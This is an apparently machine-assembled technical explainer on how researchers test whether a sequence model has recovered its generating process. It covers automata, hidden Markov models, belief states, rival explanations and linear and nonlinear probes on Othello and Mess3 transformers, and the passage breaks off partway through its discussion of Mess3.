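# Tests for whether a sequence model has recovered a specific generating process

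## What it means to recover a generating process

A sequence model assigns probabilities to the next token, given the tokens so far. A token is one item from a fixed list, such as a word fragment, a chess move or a turn at a crossroads. Language models are the best-known sequence models, but researchers also train small ones on board games, travel routes and artificial processes, because they know exactly what produced the data. They can then test whether a model has learned that process or only something else that predicts well. The difference may not show on ordinary data, but it tends to show on sequences unlike the training data, where a model that hasn't learned the process can fail without warning.

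### How a sequence model learns

Training adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens that really came next get higher probabilities. The quantity to minimise is the next-token loss: the sum of −log *q* over the tokens of a sequence, averaged over sequences, where *q* is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Write $P$ for the distribution of the training sequences and $Q_\theta$ for the distribution over whole sequences that follows from a model with parameters $\theta$. Then, as *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) shows for the limit of unlimited data,

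$$\text{loss}(\theta) = H(P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q_\theta).$$

The first term, the entropy of the data, is the same for every model. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one and is zero only when the two agree. So a model with the lowest possible loss predicts as well as the process allows. But the divergence weights each sequence by how often it occurs, so an error on a sequence that occurs once in a million adds almost nothing to the loss.

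Most models in this field are transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) identifies as the standard architecture for large language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes their parts. An embedding turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron, which works on each position separately. Every layer reads from a running sum, called the residual stream, and adds its result back in. An unembedding turns the final sum into a score for each possible next token.

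A network's activations are the numbers it computes internally while reading a sequence. Researchers most often inspect those in the residual stream, which holds 64 numbers at each position in the small transformers of *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024). The loss doesn't directly constrain these numbers, so training can produce any arrangement of them that predicts well.

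### Two kinds of generating process

A generating process has states, a transition rule for how one state follows another, and an output rule for which tokens appear. Its latent state is the state it is in at a given moment, which the tokens do not show directly.

A deterministic finite automaton, the simpler kind, has five parts: a finite set of states $Q$, an alphabet of tokens $\Sigma$, a transition function $\delta$ that maps a state and a token to the next state, a start state $q_0$, and a set $F$ of accepting states. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) simplifies this definition by making every state accepting except a single reject state that can't be left, so a sequence is valid if it never enters that state.

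A walker on a short line makes a good example. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, use versions with two to five positions. With three, and the walker starting at position 1, the rules are:

| Position | after L (left) | after ⊥ (stay) | after R (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reject | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | reject |

The sequence R R L leads to position 2, and so does the single token R. The automaton determines only which tokens are legal, so generating training data also requires probabilities. Here, each token is drawn uniformly from the legal ones. Anyone who knows the rules and has read the tokens can work out the position exactly.

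In a hidden Markov model that is generally not so, because the transitions are random and the same token can come from different states. Shai and colleagues write such a process as one matrix per token, with entries $T^{(x)}_{ij} = \Pr(x, s_j \mid s_i)$: the probability of emitting token $x$ and moving to state $j$, starting from state $i$. Their simplest example, the Zero-One-Random process, produces strings of the form 01R01R…, where each R is a fair coin flip between 0 and 1. With its three states in the order "emit 0", "emit 1", "emit at random", the matrices are

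$$T^{(0)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0\\ \tfrac12 & 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad T^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 1\\ \tfrac12 & 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Someone who starts reading in the middle does not know the state at first, but can always determine it within three tokens. In Mess3, the other three-state process that Shai and colleagues use, no number of tokens is enough. At each step, Mess3 stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the others with probability 0.05 each. It then emits the resulting state's own token with probability 0.85 and each of the two other tokens with probability 0.075. Every state can emit every token, so an ideal observer can have at most a belief state, a probability distribution over the latent states.

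### The formal definition

Vafa, Chen and colleagues define recovery for automata. Let $L^W(q)$ be the set of continuations (strings of tokens that may follow) that are valid from state $q$ of the automaton $W$, and let $L^m(s)$ be the set of continuations to which the model $m$ gives positive probability after the sequence $s$. The model recovers the automaton if

$$L^W(q) = L^m(s) \quad \text{for every accepting state } q \text{ and every sequence } s \text{ that leads to } q.$$

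For the walker, this means that after R R, R ⊥ R, or any other route to position 3, the model must allow L L and ⊥ L R and rule out anything that starts with R. Real networks give every token a nonzero probability, so a tester picks a threshold (0.01 in the main experiments of Vafa and colleagues) and treats any token below it as ruled out.

The definition covers continuations of every length, but a network produces one token at a time. It is enough to check next tokens, because a model recovers the automaton if and only if, after every valid sequence, it gives positive probability to exactly the legal next tokens. Recovery implies this condition because single tokens are themselves continuations. The converse holds because the reject state has no exit, so a continuation is valid only if each of its steps is legal. A model that gets every step right after every valid sequence therefore gets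 every continuation right.

This seems to justify a very easy check, the legal-next-token test, which feeds the model sequences and counts how often its top-ranked next token is legal. Researchers used it on chess and Othello models before Vafa and colleagues examined it. The test requires much less than the proposition does, since it checks only one token after each sequence. On the walker, staying put (⊥) is legal everywhere, so a model that always ranks ⊥ first scores 100 per cent without tracking the position.

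The definition itself also has a gap, because it covers which continuations are possible but not how likely they are. For Mess3, where every string is possible, any model that never assigns a token zero probability would satisfy it. Hidden Markov models need a stricter comparison, and *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) defines one. It uses the total variation distance between the true distribution over whole sequences and the one produced by running the model token by token. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event.

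### Why nearly exact is not nearly complete

The proposition holds when prediction is exact but degrades badly when it is not. Vafa and colleagues demonstrate this with an invented game, cumulative Connect-4. Two players drop disks into a grid with seven columns and *n* rows until the grid is full, even if someone gets four in a row. A move is legal if its column has room, so the state is the number of disks in each column. A model that gives every column probability 1/7, whatever the players have done so far, contains no information about the board. Yet with 1,000 rows, every move it predicts is legal in about 99.3 per cent of states. A column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 disks and has room in all but one of those 1,001 cases, so the share of states with no full column is $(1000/1001)^7$.

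The uniform model also comes close to the ideal on boards reached in actual play, which are not drawn evenly from all possible boards. If the players choose at random among the legal columns, the seven columns fill at nearly the same pace, and the first fills up, on average, only about 300 moves before the end of a 7,000-move game. Until then, the ideal prediction gives each column a probability of exactly 1/7. By a rough calculation, the uniform model's loss over the whole game is 1.95 nats per token, about 0.02 above the ideal (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is the natural one).

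In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained 15 small transformers on four-state hidden Markov models until their loss was within roughly 0.02 nats of the ideal predictor's. Attempts to reconstruct the transition rule from their activations still gave quite different results. Where the tokens revealed the latent state well, the reconstruction's divergence from the true rule was 0.114, compared with 0.379 for a shuffled control. Where the tokens revealed little, the reconstruction was no better than the control (0.360 against 0.367). A small excess loss is weaker evidence of recovery in the second setting, because knowing the state improves prediction only slightly there.

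Connect-4 poses a problem because different states can allow the same sequences of moves in the near future. If every column has fewer than *k* disks, any sequence of *n* − *k* moves is legal. A distinguishing continuation is one that is legal from one state but not from the other. For one pair of boards that Vafa and colleagues draw, the shortest has four moves, while about 8.8 × 10²⁷ continuations of 29 moves are legal from both boards. A test that looks one token ahead cannot distinguish these boards, and the uniform model does not distinguish any boards.

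Minimising next-token loss can have benefits beyond the next token. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that, with a suitable choice of model size, it yields a model whose next *k* tokens no recurrent neural network up to a fixed size and running time can distinguish from real ones with an advantage greater than ε. But the guarantee is about the training distribution, and ε leaves room for rare failures, such as those in the late moves of a Connect-4 game. The theorem also covers only behaviour, while much of the argument over recovery is about what happens inside the network.

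### Three claims under one word

When people say that a model has recovered a process, they may mean that its outputs match those of the process, that its activations represent the process's states, or that it uses those states in its computation. A model can meet one of these criteria without meeting all three.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues define recovery as matching outputs. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) decline to infer anything about a system's internals from such a match. Their example is a program that predicts every tic-tac-toe board perfectly by looking up the moves so far in a table. They think it unhelpful to say that this program has a model of the game. Such a table is feasible only because tic-tac-toe is so small, but the example shows that perfect behaviour on a finite set of sequences does not settle how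 a system works.

Li and colleagues require a simple function, typically a linear one, that maps the activations to the state. They also require that no equally simple function of the raw input do this as well, since otherwise the result could be due to the data rather than the network. There is a good argument that a recurrent network with matching outputs must represent the states, at least in some form, because it carries its past forward only in its internal state, and ideal prediction needs everything in the past that bears on the future. Shai and colleagues make this argument but concede that the implication is much less obvious for transformers. A transformer can access earlier positions at every step, so it has less need to keep a summary of them.

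A network can represent states that play no part in its predictions. Li and colleagues imagine activations split into two halves, with the state written in one and the later layers reading only the other. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) reports a similar case in a transformer that Shai and colleagues had trained on Mess3. A plain linear regression recovered the belief state from the activations with a mean squared error below 0.0001, but shifting the activations along the directions it found barely changed the network's predictions. Shifting them along directions found by a less accurate regression changed the predictions much as the theory requires. So the network did use the belief state, but the more accurate regression had found the wrong directions. To compute with the states, a network must also update them by the process's own transition rule. Shai and colleagues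 say they established that the network represents belief states but did not test for a circuit that updates them.

### False results and the kinds of test

A false positive is a test result that supports recovery in a model that has not recovered the process, such as the always-stay walker's perfect score. A false negative is a result that counts against recovery in a model that has recovered the process. Shai and colleagues mention a possible example, a transformer with hand-chosen weights. It perfectly predicts a process of two random bits followed by their exclusive-or (1 if the bits differ, 0 if not), but it does not hold the belief states in linear form. A test for linear structure alone would wrongly count against recovery. Whether a result is false depends on the claim being tested. The accurate regression on Mess3 showed that the belief state could be read from the activations, but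 it was misleading evidence about what the network used.

Five kinds of test bear on these claims. A probe is a small predictor trained to read the latent state or belief state from a frozen model's activations. An intervention changes the activations during a run to see whether the predictions change as they would if the process were in a different state. Comparisons of continuations use only the model's outputs. They check that the model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state, and different continuations after two that lead to different states. Out-of-distribution tests use valid sequences unlike the training data. Sometimes an adversary searches for the sequences most likely to make the model break the rules, as *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) does with chess. Fine-tuning tests, such as the one Vafa, Chang and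 colleagues devised, train the model a little further on a new task whose answers depend only on the latent state, then check whether its answers on other sequences also depend only on the state.

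## Writing down the states and the rival explanations

Every test of recovery compares the model with a target that the tester has to write down first. Mistakes at this stage look like findings about the model. A tester who lists too many states will fault the model for ignoring distinctions that don't affect prediction, and one who overlooks a simple rule that passes the same test will credit the model with a process it never learned.

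This section uses the walker from the previous section as its example, now in the five-position version of Vafa, Chang and colleagues. The start and the rules are the same, except that R is illegal at position 5 instead of 3, and S replaces the earlier table's ⊥ as the token for staying put.

### Merging states that no continuation separates

A tester might describe the walker by its position together with its last token. Nothing in that description is false, but the last token has no effect on what may follow, so "position 3, arrived by R" and "position 3, arrived by L" are one state under two names. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, which John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the late 1950s, gives the exact rule for merging. In the form that Vafa, Chen and colleagues use, two sequences $s_1$ and $s_2$ are equivalent under a set $\mathcal{L}$ of valid sequences if

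$$s_1 x \in \mathcal{L} \iff s_2 x \in \mathcal{L} \quad \text{for every continuation } x.$$

A finite automaton can recognise $\mathcal{L}$ if and only if the number of equivalence classes is finite, and the smallest such automaton has exactly one state per class. One state per class is enough because adding the same token to two equivalent sequences leaves them equivalent, so the class and the token together determine the next class. With fewer states, two inequivalent sequences would share a state, so the automaton would accept both or reject both after every continuation, and for at least one continuation it would be wrong about one of them.

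The walker has six classes, one for each position and one for all the sequences that have already broken a rule. Four short continuations tell the positions apart:

| Position | L | R | L L | R R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | illegal | legal | illegal | legal |
| 2 | legal | legal | illegal | legal |
| 3 | legal | legal | legal | legal |
| 4 | legal | legal | legal | illegal |
| 5 | legal | illegal | legal | illegal |

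For two positions *i* < *j*, the shortest distinguishing continuation has length min(*i*, 6 − *j*). One token is enough for seven of the ten pairs. The other three pairs, formed from positions 2, 3 and 4, need two tokens because those positions allow the same next tokens.

Merging equivalent states helps prevent false negatives. In cumulative Connect-4, only the height of each column affects the legal moves, so a model can predict them without tracking which player owns each disk. If a test probed for the disks' colours, such a model would wrongly be marked down for not representing them.

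A list of states can also leave out something the process depends on. Vafa, Chen and colleagues also trained transformers on taxi routes in Manhattan, where each sequence names an origin and a destination, lists the turns and finishes with an end token. The end token is legal only at the destination, so each state is a pair (current intersection, destination). The map has 4,580 intersections, which gives about 21 million pairs. It would be easy to list only the intersections as states, but a probe for the current intersection, even a perfectly accurate one, would not test whether the model tracks the destination.

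### Grouping histories by their futures

The Myhill–Nerode rule puts all histories in one class when every string is possible, as in Mess3 or when someone tosses two differently biased coins in turn, always starting with the same one. A good predictor of the coins must still know which one comes next. The rule for random processes compares probabilities: two histories $h$ and $h'$ (the tokens so far) are equivalent if

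$$\Pr(x \mid h) = \Pr(x \mid h') \quad \text{for every future string } x.$$

*The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) traces this rule to work from 1989 that took the idea of reconstructing a chaotic system's state from a time series and adapted it to automata theory.

Shalizi and Crutchfield (*Computational Mechanics*, 1999) call the resulting classes causal states and describe how to find them by refinement. Their method groups histories by the distribution of the next token, then splits the groups by the distribution of the next two tokens, and continues until no group splits. The walker's groups are {1}, {2, 3, 4} and {5} after one token, and all five positions separate after two. Probabilities can also distinguish two states through strings that are legal from both. L S has probability 1/6 from position 2, because the L leads to the boundary, where only two options remain, but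 1/9 from position 3.

Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that causal states predict as well as the whole history does, and that any other set of states that predicts equally well can only split causal states into finer ones, not mix them. A state that combined histories from two causal states would have a mixture of their two distributions over futures, and a mixture is more uncertain than its parts are on average. The causal states are therefore the simplest set of states that predicts this well, and the only one that simple.

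Suppose a model keeps separate counts of the L's and R's it has read. Its internal state after R differs from its state after R R L, though both sequences lead to position 2. The model can still predict perfectly despite this splitting, because the counts determine the walker's position, which is 1 plus the number of R's minus the number of L's.

Two conditions of the theorem matter for testing. First, it concerns futures of every length, and a coarser grouping can do just as well if only the next few tokens count. Second, it exempts histories with probability zero, on which an equally simple and accurate predictor may do anything. This exemption matters when the rules allow more than the data contain. For example, one of the Manhattan training sets consisted only of shortest paths. A perfect predictor of those routes would rule out legal detours, so it would have learned the process that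 produced its data but would still fail the definition of recovery for the street map. The tester has to decide whether the claim is about the process that produced the routes or the street map.

### Belief states as the target

When tokens don't reveal the latent state, the belief state is a better target than the state itself because it depends only on what the model has read. For example, after reading a single 0 from the Zero-One-Random process, an ideal observer who names the most likely state is right two times in three. A probe scored against the actual state can't beat that, however good the model is.

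Shai and colleagues give the rule for updating it. Write the current belief as a row vector $\eta$ with one probability per latent state. When token $x$ arrives, the new belief is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Each entry of the numerator is the probability that the process emits $x$ and moves to that state. The denominator adds these entries up, which gives the probability of $x$ under the old belief.

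The Zero-One-Random process spends a third of its time in each state, so an observer who starts at a random moment begins with (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), in the order "emit 0", "emit 1", "emit at random". Suppose the tokens are 1, 0, 1. The matrices from the previous section give

$$\begin{aligned}
(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)\,T^{(1)} &= (\tfrac16, 0, \tfrac13), &&\text{sum } \tfrac12, &&\text{new belief } (\tfrac13, 0, \tfrac23);\\
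(\tfrac13,0,\tfrac23)\,T^{(0)} &= (\tfrac13, \tfrac13, 0), &&\text{sum } \tfrac23, &&\text{new belief } (\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0);\\
(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)\,T^{(1)} &= (0, 0, \tfrac12), &&\text{sum } \tfrac12, &&\text{new belief } (0, 0, 1).
\end{aligned}$$

After the third token the observer is certain that a random bit comes next. Working through every string in this way produces seven belief states:

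| Tokens read | Belief | Probability that 0 comes next | Probability that 0 0 comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 0 | (1/3, 2/3, 0) | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1 | (1/3, 0, 2/3) | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 0 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 0 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 | (0, 0, 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 |

Three states are enough to generate the sequence, but predicting it from a random starting point takes seven. In Mess3, also a three-state process, the beliefs form a fractal, and new ones keep appearing however long the observer reads. Shai and colleagues stress that predicting takes more than generating, because a predictor has to learn the process and also infer its current state from the tokens.

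The right belief also depends on what the model sees. If every sequence begins at the walker's start, the belief is always certain. If the training data are excerpts cut from the middle of long walks, the initial belief is (2, 3, 3, 3, 2)/13, because the walker spends less time at the ends. After L L, it becomes exactly one third each for positions 1, 2 and 3. Scoring the model against the true position would then count errors that no predictor could avoid.

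Using the belief from the wrong point in the sequence can also cause errors. In the hidden Markov models that X uses, each state emits its token before the process moves to the next state. The sequence model predicts each token from only the earlier ones, so X compares the model's activations with the belief about the current state before that token is observed, not the sharper belief afterward.

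### Rivals that pass the same tests

A rival is a rule that the model might follow instead of the target. It is worth writing down only together with a case where it implies something different. For the walker, four such cases are:

| Rival | Sequences to compare | What the process allows | What the rival implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token partition | R and R R (positions 2 and 3) | L L only after R R | the same continuations after both |
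| Last three tokens | S S S and R S S S (positions 1 and 2) | L only after R S S S | the same next tokens after both |
| Step number | R L and R R (positions 1 and 3) | L only after R R | the same next tokens after both |
| Separate counts of L and R | R and R R L (both position 2) | the same continuations | the same continuations from different internal states |

**The next-token partition** groups states by which single tokens may follow, so it lumps positions 2, 3 and 4 together. A model that carried only the group forward would soon make mistakes, because an L from that group only sometimes leads to position 1. But a transformer can attend to the whole sequence, so it can compute the position in its early layers and pass on only the group, which is enough to predict the next token. This rival explanation therefore mostly concerns what later layers hold, or what the model uses when it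 learns a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues found signs of it in Othello. When they fine-tuned a model to output the full board, it often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves as the true one.

Some processes can't be used to test this rival explanation. In Mess3, each belief state has a different next-token distribution, so a representation of those distributions also distinguishes the belief states. Shai and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on the exclusive-or process, which has 36 belief states, many with identical next-token predictions. Distances between the transformer's representations of these states matched the distances between the true beliefs well (R² = 0.95) and the distances between next-token predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). The comparison somewhat favours the beliefs, because the regression that extracted the representations was trained to predict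 them. Even so, the low R² for next-token predictions is hard to explain if the network kept only next-token information.

**The last few tokens** predict the walker surprisingly well, although they rarely reveal its position. Four tokens fix the position only if they are L L L L or R R R R, which happens about once in 175 windows late in a long walk. But knowing the position improves prediction only slightly. An ideal predictor's loss at that stage is 0.97 nats per token, while a predictor that knows only how common each token is reaches 1.09. Every model that uses recent tokens sensibly falls within that gap of 0.12 nats. Runs of S expose a model that relies only on the last few tokens, because they push the informative moves out of its window.

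**The step number** can be enough to predict the data if every sequence starts in the same state. The Zero-One-Random process cycles through its three states in a fixed order, so a model that counts tokens modulo 3 and ignores their values would predict it as well as possible. Counting modulo 2 works for the two coins. Starting the training sequences at a random point in the cycle removes this shortcut, and test sequences that start at a different point would expose a model that had already learned it.

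A similar shortcut arises from the way testers sample sequences. Vafa, Chang and colleagues noticed that two randomly drawn Othello sequences almost never reached the same board unless one was a reordering of the other. A model that only recognised reorderings would therefore have appeared to track the board. To prevent this, they chose one board that many openings reach and used 210 ten-move openings that lead to it, all reorderings of one another. Recognising a reordering then no longer helped to tell which of the shorter sequences within those openings shared a board.

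**Structure in an untrained network** matters only for tests that look inside, because an untrained network's predictions are useless. A network with random weights still mixes information about recent tokens into its activations, and a probe may need nothing more. X ran the same analyses on trained transformers, untrained ones and a plain record of the last four tokens. One analysis predicted the exact belief from the activations. The other sorted the activations into four clusters, matched each cluster to a latent state and estimated the transition rule from the moves between clusters. The figures are KL divergences from the truth, so lower is better, and "easy", "medium" and "hard" refer to how well the tokens reveal the state:

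| | Belief, easy | Belief, medium | Belief, hard | Transitions, easy | Transitions, medium | Transitions, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.0291 | 0.0246 | 0.0029 | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Untrained | 0.0319 | 0.0247 | 0.0029 | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Last four tokens | 0.0272 | 0.0114 | 0.0004 | 1.032 | 0.964 | 0.779 |

The belief analysis rules out neither rival. Four raw tokens do at least as well as the trained network in every setting. In the transition analysis, training makes a clear difference only in the medium setting, by an average of 0.049 over five random seeds (p = 0.009). Training added almost nothing in the easy setting, although that setting looked like the best evidence of recovery when the only comparison was with shuffled labels. The poor transition figures for the last four tokens are weaker evidence than they look, because clustering raw token histories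 into four groups may be a bad way to extract a state from them. The belief analysis shows that the histories contain the information.

### What outputs can and cannot identify

Suppose a tester has ruled out the rival explanations, and the model's outputs match the process wherever the tester has checked. In *Identifiability of finite-state ε-machines from finite summaries*, Wieczyński (2026) separates three conclusions that people sometimes conflate. The first is that two processes give the same probability to every string. The second is that their ε-machines (their causal states and the transitions between them) are identical except for the names of the states. The third is that one fixed, finite table of probabilities is enough to prove that the machines are identical in this way. For the stationary finite-state processes he studies, the first conclusion implies the second, but the third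 needs further assumptions.

Two hidden Markov models with *r* and *s* states give the same probability to every string if they do so for all strings of up to *r* + *s* − 1 tokens, a classical result. Running both models on a string produces *r* + *s* state weights, which can be written as one vector. The difference between the two probabilities is a linear function of this vector. The vectors from all strings up to a given length span a space that starts at one dimension and can't exceed *r* + *s*. Each increase in length adds at least one dimension until the growth stops for good, so strings longer than *r* + *s* − 1 tokens add no new direction in which the models could differ.

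Strings of up to nine tokens are enough to distinguish the walker from any rival with at most five states, and there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 strings of nine tokens. But nobody knows how many states to allow a transformer. Even a rival that reads only the last four tokens can have 121 states, counting the shorter histories at the start, which raises the bound to 125 tokens. Six tokens are enough to rule out any such rival, however, because S S S S L is illegal and R S S S S L is legal. The four tokens before L are the same in both strings, so the rival cannot get both right.

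Wieczyński's own bound depends on how quickly tokens reveal the state instead of the number of states. He applies it to binary processes in which the last *m* tokens determine the probability of the next one, with a different probability for each combination. For *m* = 10, the classical bound is 2,047 tokens and his is 22. His bound covers only processes in which some finite string fixes the state with certainty, so it doesn't help with Mess3.

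These theorems assume exact probabilities. They don't specify how many samples a tester needs, and near agreement up to the bound guarantees nothing about longer strings. Even exact next-token probabilities can miss part of a process. For example, a source might produce only 0s with probability θ and only 1s otherwise. The first token then determines every later one, whatever θ is, so a tester who always supplies at least one token will never learn θ.

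Even complete agreement on every string doesn't determine the internal workings, because infinitely many hidden Markov models generate the same process. For example, splitting the walker's position 3 into "3, last entered from the left" and "3, last entered from the right" changes no output. Vafa, Chang and colleagues illustrate the same kind of gap by comparing Kepler's geometric account of the planets' orbits with Newton's mechanics. An ε-machine is minimal only among machines in which the current state and the next token determine the next state, so its minimality doesn't remove the ambiguity. A machine without that property can be smaller than the ε-machine, as the three-state Mess3 machine is.

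In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on five small processes run side by side, with each combination of the five outputs turned into a single token. A network could hold one joint belief about all five processes, which varies in 242 dimensions, or five separate beliefs, which need only 10 in total. When the processes are independent, neither arrangement loses information and both lead to the same predictions, so they can't be distinguished by testing outputs, but they can be by examining activations. In the trained transformer, about 10 dimensions held 95 per cent of the variance in the activations, where a joint belief would have needed 135.

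## Reading the latent state with linear and nonlinear probes

When a network's outputs don't show what it represents, researchers usually train a probe on its activations. Probes are easy to train and can easily score well, even on a network that never learned the process. A probe can also fail on a network that has learned the process if the label is badly chosen.

### How to fit a probe

The tester freezes the network, feeds it sequences from the generating process and records the activations at one layer, one vector $a$ per token. The tester then labels each vector using the rules of the process. For the walker, the vector after R R L is labeled "position 2". For Mess3, whose tokens never reveal the state, the label is the exact belief. The tester fits the probe on some of the sequences, scores it on the rest, and repeats this for every layer.

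For beliefs, a linear probe is an ordinary regression. It predicts the belief $b$ as $Wa + c$, and the fit picks the $W$ and $c$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \lVert b_i - (W a_i + c)\rVert^2 .$$

A linear probe that predicts beliefs is usually scored by R², the share of the variance in the beliefs that its predictions account for. When the label is one of a few options, the linear probe computes $\mathrm{softmax}(Wa)$, where softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to one. A nonlinear probe is typically a small network with one hidden layer, $\mathrm{softmax}(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2 a))$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

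The held-out data should consist of whole sequences. Neighbouring positions in one sequence share most of their history and often their state, so a random split of individual vectors puts near-copies of the training data in the test set. When sequences are short and the vocabulary is small, the tester can instead use every possible sequence, as Emneby and colleagues did for the 9,840 Mess3 sequences of up to length eight. This leaves no data to hold out, so the safeguard against overfitting is having far more sequences than probe weights.

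A linear probe can do little computation of its own. Each of the network's layers also starts by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, so whatever a linear probe can read is available to the next layer in one step. But the network may hold the state in a form that a linear probe can't read, which would produce a false negative. A nonlinear probe can detect some of these other forms, but it risks a false positive because it may compute the state itself. If the activations preserve the input, a large enough probe can learn any task on top of them, as Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. At the extreme, a probe could recover the tokens from the first layer and run the walker's transition table itself.

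### The Othello board

The best-known example of a false negative comes from Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token records only the square where a player put a disc, so the transcript does not include colours. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, and a single move can flip discs that have not changed for half the game. The trained network's top-ranked move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time.

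For each of the 64 squares, Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether it was empty, black or white. The table gives the error rates at each layer, in per cent. The last column comes from Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu's *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023). They trained their own network of the same size and used different labels.

| Layer | Linear, black/white, untrained network | Linear, black/white, trained network | Nonlinear, black/white, untrained network | Nonlinear, black/white, trained network | Linear, mine/yours, trained network |
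|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 11.3 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 4.6 | 0.5 |

The linear black/white probe's error rate never fell below 20 per cent and was only a few points lower than on the untrained network. The nonlinear probe's error rate fell to 1.7 per cent, while on the untrained network the extra hidden layer made almost no improvement. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

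The first half of that conclusion has held up. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) reused the same network and changed only the labels. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" otherwise, instead of black or white. A linear probe then reached 99.6 per cent accuracy, better than the best nonlinear black/white probe. Hazineh and colleagues got almost the same figures from their own network.

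A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let $r$ be +1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let $p$ be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour, with black as +1, is then $c = r\,p$. Suppose a network stores both $r$ and $p$ as directions. Since $r^2 = 1$, the average of $c \cdot r$ is the average of $p$, which is about zero because the players take turns. Similarly, the average of $c \cdot p$ is the average of $r$, which is also near zero. Neither $r$ nor $p$ has a useful correlation with the colour, so a linear probe can't get the colour from them, but a nonlinear probe can by multiplying the two.

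The linear black/white probe mostly detected which squares were occupied. After $t$ moves the board has $4 + t$ discs, so over a 60-move game about 53 per cent of the squares are full on average. A probe that identified every empty square but guessed the colour of each disc at random would be wrong about 26.5 per cent of the time. The error rate was nearly the same for the untrained network and only a little lower for the trained one. Occupied squares are easy to find because they are the squares in the transcript, and Nanda and colleagues could distinguish them linearly with 98.9 per cent accuracy right after the first attention layer.

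So the state was linearly encoded all along, in a coding that suits the game better because the legal moves depend only on which discs belong to the player to move and which to the opponent. Relabelling the states doesn't affect whether a model meets the formal definition of recovery, but it can change whether a linear probe succeeds. The tester should therefore try other codings of the state and a nonlinear probe before counting a failed linear probe against recovery. In Othello, the nonlinear probe's success suggested that a better coding might exist. When many codings are tried, one may score well by luck, so the best one should be tested on fresh data against the same baselines.

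The baselines in this literature vary in quality. Nanda and colleagues report an accuracy of 34 to 37 per cent for a probe on an untrained network, but always answering "empty" would score about 47 per cent, so that baseline is too easy to beat. A harder one would be a record of who played on each square, which matches the true board except where discs have since been flipped. Some of the 91 per cent accuracy at layer 1 may reflect only such a record. The rise from there to 99.5 per cent is better evidence that the network computes the flips.

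Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, distrust trained probes, partly because they pick up spurious correlations and don't show how the information is arranged overall. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and learned maps from one model's activations to another's, and the mapped activations matched closely. This method needs no labels, but it seems to give weaker evidence that the models represent the board, because networks that share training games could match on anything those games have in common.

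### Belief states in Mess3 and RRXOR

The moves in an Othello game fully determine the board state. Shai and colleagues asked the harder question of whether a network represents uncertainty about the state. They trained four-layer transformers with a ten-token context and regressed the exact beliefs on the residual stream.

For Mess3, the regression found a plane in the 64-dimensional final layer on which the activations reproduce the fractal of true beliefs, with a mean squared error of 0.0004. The fractal appeared gradually during training. Fitting the map on a fifth of the data and testing it on the rest, a thousand times over, hardly changed the error. Shuffling the beliefs among the input sequences made the regression send every activation to the centre of the triangle, as least squares does when the labels are unrelated to the inputs.

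None of these controls deals with next-token prediction. In Mess3, an observer who gives state $j$ a belief of $b_j$ should predict that state's own token with probability

$$p_j = 0.114 + 0.659\, b_j .$$

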